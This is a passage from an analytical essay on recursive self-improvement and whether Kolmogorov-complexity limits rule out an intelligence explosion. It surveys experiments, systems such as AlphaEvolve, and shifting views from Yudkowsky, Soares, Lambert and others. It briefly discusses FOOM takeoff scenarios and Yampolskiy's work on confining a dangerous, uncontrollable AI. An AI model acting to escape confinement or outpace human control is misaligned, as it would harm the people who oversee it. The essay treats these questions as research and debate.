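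To test the difference between agreement and correction, Zenil and colleagues built a collection of 11,250 rules that generate sequences of 0s and 1s. They picked 48 rules and gave a learning program the first eight digits from each. The program then went through 14 rounds of learning in one of three ways:

- It added a digit predicted by its own current best rule.
- It received the true digit at a randomly chosen position.
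- It received the true digit at the position where its leading candidate rules disagreed most.

When the program learned from its own predictions, it ended up getting 53.8% of the later digits right, barely better than guessing, and identified one of the 48 rules. When it learned from random true digits, it got 99.0% right and identified 42 rules. When it chose its questions, it got 100% right and identified all 48. In all three cases, the program's best rule agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so that agreement did not show whether the program was improving.

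The first method predictably did poorly, because the program learned nothing about the hidden rule after the start. Singling out one of 11,250 rules takes about 13.5 yes-or-no answers, and the other two methods supplied up to 14 beyond the first eight. Between those two methods, choosing the questions cut the average time to find the rule from 7.25 rounds to 5.04. A better learner can thus speed up its own grounding, though it still has to wait for the answers. This is a small example of the feedback that an intelligence explosion needs.

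### Systems that check their own proposals

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs. The models propose changes, other software runs and scores each changed program, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard approach, which applies a method from 1969 twice, needs 49.

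AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on, by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training by about 1%. Measured running times confirmed that an AI system had improved the process that produces its successors. This refutes the headline, although a 1% saving is far from an intelligence explosion.

Developers can also use automatic checks in training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned by attempting problems and receiving a reward when its answer passed a simple check. It started from a model trained on ordinary text but saw no worked solutions during this training. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

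Andrew Zhao and colleagues went further that year with a method called Absolute Zero, in which the model also makes up the problems. The problems are about short programs, so a computer can find the right answers by running the code. A model with 7 billion parameters gained about ten percentage points on average across programming and mathematics tests, without any training problems from people. According to the blogger's headline, the model should have gotten worse, because nearly all the training material in this stage came from the model itself.

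Researchers disagree about how much such training adds. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that, given many attempts per problem, the original models solved at least as many problems as the ones trained with automatic checks. On this view, the training mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. That fits the data-processing inequality, since a checker that only runs code adds no new facts about the world. However, the study predates the strongest systems of 2026 and doesn't show what much longer training can achieve.

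Reliability alone can also matter a great deal. If one mistake ruins a 50-step task, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 60%.

All these systems work in areas where checking is quick and hard to fool. Zenil and colleagues point out that language models have made proposals very easy to generate, so the bottleneck becomes deciding which ones are good. This is a better argument about the speed of takeoff than anything in the early version, because it applies to AI systems that companies build. Like the argument from scarce data, it is weaker for AI research than for medicine.

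### More search, same data

The data-processing inequality holds for any amount of computing power. Zenil and colleagues define "accessible information" as how much of the information in the data a learner can use with given resources. Like the epiplexity that Finzi and colleagues propose, it is a measure for learners with limited resources. More computing can increase accessible information without new data, up to the limit that the inequality sets.

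The researchers tested this with the same 48 rules. Each learner saw 16 digits and had to predict the next 64. Some learners searched explicitly for rules that fitted the digits, and the researchers gradually raised their search budget to let them consider longer descriptions. With the largest budget, a learner that gave every fitting rule an equal vote predicted 74.8% of the digits correctly. A small neural network of the same general type as a language model predicted 54.4% correctly. It didn't search for rules, so the search budget didn't affect it.

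The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the searching learners had a list of candidates sure to include the right rule, while the network started from nothing. The result is also awkward for supporters of Solomonoff's approach, because a learner that gave shorter programs more weight got only 65.4% right. Still, the searching learners improved while the data stayed the same, which is what a defender of self-improvement needs to show.

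### Twenty-six models and three digits

The latest version also includes a test of real language models. Some researchers think that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. If so, they should share one of its guarantees, which is that a predictor that mixes several methods never does much worse than any one of them. If it gives one method a weight of 10%, it can fall behind that method by at most log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, on any sequence. Falling one bit behind means giving the sequence half the probability that the method gives it.

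Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of models from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on predicting sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared the models with a simple method that predicts the next digit from how often each digit has appeared so far.

After 24 digits, every model was more than 3.32 bits behind the simple method on its worst sequence. The best was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. A gap of 36.5 bits means the model gave the sequence a probability about 100 billion times lower than the simple method did. On sequences of up to 256 digits, the three best models leveled off at roughly 7 to 13 bits behind, while the gap kept growing for three others. The worst case for the best three was a random sequence, so they apparently predicted patterns where there were none.

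The figure of 3.32 bits depends on giving the simple method a weight of 10%. A mixture that gave it a weight between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 8,000 would level off where the best three did, so those three may still have a weaker form of the guarantee. The set-up also affects the results. The researchers ignored any probability that a model gave to anything other than the three digits, which was up to 83% of the total for one model. In a related measurement, larger models seemed to behave more like Solomonoff's method in one family and less like it in another, but part of this pattern disappeared when the researchers put spaces between the digits.

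None of the 26 models was trained on its own output or changed its own code during the test, so the results don't measure self-improvement. They do count against the claim that today's language models are approximate Solomonoff predictors, but a model that predicts random digits badly can still be good at writing faster training software.

One finding bears weakly on self-improvement. Models from the same family tended to depart from the ideal mixture in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.29 for models from different families. If this holds more generally, a model is a poor judge of other models in its family because it shares their mistakes. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing another result, and they call it exploratory.

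The subtitle of the latest version still says that self-improvement and the Singularity "Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis". Zenil and colleagues use "symbolic model synthesis" to mean building explicit models, such as programs, equations or proofs, and testing them against something independent. They give no date or probability for the Singularity, and they accept that a neural network could do all of this without a separate symbolic part. They also write that Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leading models are Fable and Astra, have already adopted such methods. If they are right, the strongest current systems already have some of what the subtitle implies is missing.

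## Who changed position

Some people in this debate corrected a technical claim, and others found a new argument for the conclusion they already held. A few changed their view of takeoff, and they gave reasons unrelated to Kolmogorov complexity.

### The skeptics

In June 2008 Mahoney wrote that no machine could print one more complex than itself, but by September he had corrected this to the logarithmic bound. This is his only clear change of position, and it did not change his doubts about RSI. A search found nothing he wrote on RSI after 2010, so it is unknown whether the success of language models, which he had studied for years, changed his mind.

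Yampolskiy was already worried about AI before he surveyed the limits of RSI in 2015, so his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, doesn't show a change of position. In 2012 he published a paper on how to confine a dangerous AI, and his survey ends with the security implications of self-improving software. His warnings are compatible with the limits because he thought real systems were probably very far from reaching them. It is unclear whether he still accepts Mahoney's argument, but his warnings don't depend on it.

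It is also unclear whether @atroyn ever answered DaemonicSigil. Zenil revised his claims the most openly. He withdrew two of them but kept the subtitle about the Singularity.

The clearest change of mind by someone who doubted RSI came from outside the argument about complexity. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* (2026) is by a blogger who had believed since 2023 that AGI was inevitable, but that RSI was not and might even be impossible. The blogger admits that this was partly a hope. Then Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated at least a 60% chance that AI systems would be able to build their own successors without human involvement by the end of 2028. After reviewing the evidence, the blogger ended up "somewhere between Clark and Yudkowsky".

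Part of that evidence came from the blogger's own use of autoresearch, a setup released by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In it, a language model keeps changing and testing a small AI training project until it runs out of ideas, time or money. The blogger tried it on code that detects a heartbeat through a phone camera, and overnight it produced a better result than the blogger had managed in months. The blogger had also once argued that if intelligence were enough to transform the world, models that knew as much as OpenAI's o3 should already be making discoveries. By 2026 AI was producing new mathematics, so that argument had lost its force.

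The blogger changed position mainly on whether RSI will happen, and much less on how far it will go. The blogger notes that autoresearch uses a very large model to improve a tiny one, which is far from a model building its own successor. Even a working RSI loop might stall, as theoretical physics did when experiments became too expensive.

### "Those things happened first"

Yudkowsky changed his position more than the skeptics did. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI could suddenly become far more capable than the rest of the world, a scenario they called "FOOM". Yudkowsky argued mostly from recursive self-improvement. Hanson thought that ability depends on accumulated knowledge and many specialized tools, which no single laboratory could quickly replace.

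AlphaGo Zero made Yudkowsky reconsider which argument he needed. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, written in 2017, he notes that Go programs had gone from well below professional level to far above human level in about two years. DeepMind had also simplified the design, replacing the earlier version's two neural networks with one, and the program played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Yudkowsky concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He also admitted that he had lost money betting against such rapid progress.

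Hanson replied that a single system relying mainly on one simple tool is not much evidence either way. Yudkowsky had anticipated a different objection, that Go is a closed system and the real world may be full of facts an AI can only learn slowly. He wanted people who believed this to state the assumption explicitly and watch for evidence against it. Reed's argument about practice is a later version of the same objection, which nobody has settled.

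By September 2021 Yudkowsky's picture of takeoff had changed too. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), a participant asked him how likely a very fast takeoff was. Yudkowsky answered that he had been unpleasantly surprised by "how little architectural complexity" a system needs before it starts to generalize, and by how quickly such systems improve with more computing power. He could now imagine AI getting somewhat beyond human level without any recursive self-improvement, which made it more plausible to him that the world would spend a while at that stage before a FOOM.

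He still thought, though, that an AI well past human intelligence in every respect "would obviously tend to FOOM", and suspected he would too if he could copy and edit his own mind. One anonymous participant suggested that such an AI might find only marginal improvements, because current learning methods may already be close to the best possible.

Yudkowsky used "architectural complexity" to mean the complexity of the network's design, which is different from the Kolmogorov complexity in the skeptics' arguments. A trained network also contains much that it learned from data, so its Kolmogorov complexity may be high even if its design is simple. If anything, his surprise counts against the skeptics, because a simple design turned out to be enough once it had data and computing power.

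Later that month, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued about what sort of mistake this had been. Ngo thought Yudkowsky's early writing had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction. He asked whether Paul Christiano, who expected a lot of progress before any takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement (RSI), had changed Yudkowsky's mind. Yudkowsky couldn't remember being moved by Christiano on this, but said he had "shifted a lot" because of AlphaZero and deep learning in general. He said his arguments about RSI weren't false, but "other things were also true and those things happened first". Using 10,000 of Google's AI chips on a problem had turned out to be another way to get powerful abilities.

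Yudkowsky described this as a correct argument about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that the argument was incorrect because it also assumed, without saying so, that nothing else would come along and make recursive self-improvement less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted this and said the lesson was to state such premises explicitly. He partly blamed the debate with Hanson, where the audience had nodded along to Hanson's objections, so he spent his effort answering them and didn't ask whether progress might be faster than he himself expected.

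Yudkowsky says he always used RSI to explain how an AI would go far beyond human level, not how it would reach human level. He still believes that explanation, but he has changed his mind about what comes before that stage.

### The seed that nobody planted

Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, described a similar change in June 2022. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, which Rob Bensinger wrote up from Soares's outline, the two write that the "big update over the last decade" was that people might "fumble their way" to an AGI that can do extreme things before it does much self-improvement. They don't think this weakens the argument from recursive self-improvement (RSI). They say many people in 2008 believed that AI could never greatly surpass humans, and RSI was a cautious way to show that it could. AlphaZero later surpassed humans at board games without RSI.

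They do accept that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning might go. At a conference in January 2015, Soares gave it a 10% to 40% chance of leading all the way to AGI. He and Yudkowsky raised their estimates after AlphaGo.

Before deep learning took off, Yudkowsky's best guess was that the first powerful AI would be a "seed AI", a small, clean program that its makers understood and that could take over the work of improving itself. One commenter thought Soares and Bensinger gave this too little weight. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had planned to build a seed AI, and in 2011 Yudkowsky jokingly called it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". If recursive self-improvement was the plan, then it was more than a way to win arguments with people who thought AI could not get very far, and deep learning contradicted a prediction about what the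 first powerful AI would look like.

Another critic questioned the word "fumble", saying that programming ability had improved roughly in step with AI's other abilities and asking why anyone would have expected AI to become brilliant at AI research first.

The complexity argument fits a seed AI best, because a seed AI starts as a small program and rewrites itself, though even a seed AI could read books and do experiments. Deep learning replaced that idea with networks that take in enormous amounts of text, which moved real AI further from a closed system and made the logarithmic bound less relevant. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute their change of position to AlphaGo, AlphaZero and the effects of more computing power. They don't cite the move away from closed systems, though it would have been a good reason to stop worrying about the bound.

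### Does RSI still matter for deep learning?

LessWrong users discussed this question in April 2023. The user who raised it thought the answer was mostly no, because nobody can read the billions of numbers in a trained network well enough to redesign it by hand, and training a successor costs millions of dollars. Any feedback loop would therefore be slow and expensive. The user also complained that many people had stopped expecting the old kind of recursive self-improvement but were just as confident in FOOM as before.

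The best reply was that an AI doesn't have to edit those numbers, because it can improve the training code and run it again. The numbers are like a compiled program, which programmers rarely edit, and the training code is like the source. The user who started the discussion doubted that this would help much and argued, much like Naam, that each increase in intelligence would take more computing than the last.

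One commenter made an argument closer to the older debate. They argued that a seed AI could improve its fairly simple code without touching its complicated data, but a neural network mixes the two, so checking that a change hasn't damaged something important might be about as complicated as the network itself. This is a reasonable worry about checking a successor, but it doesn't limit what a program can print.

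Some apparent changes of position may only reflect different definitions of "RSI". Forethought uses the term in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* even for cases where people still do almost all the work, whereas Mahoney's definition excluded machine learning. Someone could deny RSI in Mahoney's sense and accept it in Forethought's without changing their mind.

### Friction instead of a theorem

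Skeptics of fast takeoff now have better arguments than the complexity ceiling. A good example is *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in his newsletter Interconnects. Lambert agrees that AI is already improving AI. But recursive self-improvement as people usually imagine it also requires that models can keep producing better models, that each model brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three assumptions.

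He calls the first assumption a "closed" loop, but such a loop can still take in new data.

Much of the friction arises because a better measurement doesn't always mean a more useful model. AI agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a small model's prediction error, but the best researchers have to get many ideas to work together without making anything else worse. Lambert says that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He also recalls that automatic design of neural networks caused excitement when he was a PhD student but never changed how he worked.

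He also expects diminishing returns from adding more agents, and illustrates this with Amdahl's law. If a share p of a job can be split among N workers, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

If 90% of the work can be split, ten agents finish it about 5.3 times faster, a hundred about 9.2 times faster, and ten thousand just under 10 times faster, because the other 10% still has to happen one step at a time. Lambert thinks a researcher can make good use of three or four agents, that few people get more out of 30 or 40, and that hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to produce the same ideas.

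But the formula's limit holds only if the last 10% never gets faster. People who expect an intelligence explosion think AI will take over that part too, which would raise the limit. Lambert also wrote that it would be "nearly impossible" to direct 10,000 AI workers at one problem. OpenAI did much the same thing in 2026 with the Navier–Stokes equations, though in mathematics a computer can check the result.

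Money and company politics are a smaller source of friction. Most of the improvements AI agents have made so far use less than a million dollars of computing a day. Lambert doubts that companies will let AIs run experiments costing billions without people deciding what to try.

Lambert also believes in a "complexity brake", an idea he takes from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. This idea concerns the difficulty of research, not the length of programs, so it is unrelated to Kolmogorov complexity. Allen's evidence included the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. That measure is crude because it counts all patents equally, however important the invention.

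Lambert still expected 2026 to bring a huge step in AI and thought AI might soon be able to replace most remote workers. But he expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, whom the blogger quotes, also thinks an explosion would be very difficult even with recursive self-improvement, because energy, robot factories and human institutions would slow it down.

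### A curve that bent in February

In 2008 nobody had much data to test such expectations. OpenAI published some on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), which reports how well the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining, the stage in which they learn from a very large collection of data. Like Mahoney, Pachocki treats prediction and compression as equivalent.

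The measure is log-perplexity, the logarithm of the perplexity that Shumailov's group used, and lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Small differences in log-perplexity therefore seem to matter a lot. If these are natural logarithms, 0.99 corresponds to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options at each step, and 0.76 to a choice among 2.1.

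METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how quickly log-perplexity was falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each improvement should take more computing than the last. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare evidence from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining still works.

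The steeper line covers only a few months, and progress had been uneven before. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, which would have taken more than three and a half years at the slower rate. Someone who drew a line through those two models in 2023 would have predicted much faster progress than OpenAI made over the next few years.

The curve also doesn't show why it bent. OpenAI could have used more chips, collected better data, or found better training methods, and either people or AIs could have found those methods. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks more efficient use of computing accounts for a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. But to count as evidence of an intelligence explosion, the data would have to show how much of the improvement came from AI and whether that share was growing.

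Prediction error isn't the same as ability either. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Lorica points out that GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect this training. Pachocki wants AI companies to use the measure in shared safety standards. Anthropic has objected that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning.

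The record counts against Lambert's view but doesn't refute it. Steady progress wouldn't be expected to make the line seven times steeper, yet he thought AI could help with tasks that have a single number to improve, such as lowering a model's prediction error. If the line keeps getting steeper, his forecast will be hard to defend. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of improvements in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, so the forecast may be tested soon.

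The record measures something close to what @atroyn meant by intelligence, and it shows that progress sped up. It doesn't test the complexity ceiling, because all these models learned from outside data.

| Person | First claim | Later claim | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahoney | No program can print a more complex one (June 2008) | Complexity can grow, but only logarithmically (September 2008) | Technical correction; views after 2010 unknown |
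| Yampolskiy | RSI has limits, but they are probably very far away (2015) | Advanced AI is uncontrollable (2024) | No reversal; whether he still accepts Mahoney's argument is unknown |
| @atroyn | RSI contradicts the complexity ceiling (2023) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Zenil | The share of outside data must stay above a fixed minimum (January 2026) | The share can fall to zero if it falls slowly enough (later in 2026) | Technical correction |
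| Yudkowsky, on halting | No 500-state machine can solve the halting problem for all 50-state machines (2008) | Some 500-state machine can (2008) | Technical correction |
| Yudkowsky, on takeoff | RSI is the main argument for sudden gains (2008) | Large gains can come before RSI, but FOOM follows later (2017–2021) | New argument, and a partly changed view of takeoff |
| Soares | Deep learning has a 10–40% chance of leading to AGI (2015) | AGI may do extreme things before much self-improvement (2022) | Changed view of what comes first; still defends the RSI argument |
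| The 2026 blogger | RSI might be impossible (from 2023) | RSI is plausible, but may stall (2026) | Changed view of RSI, because of new evidence |
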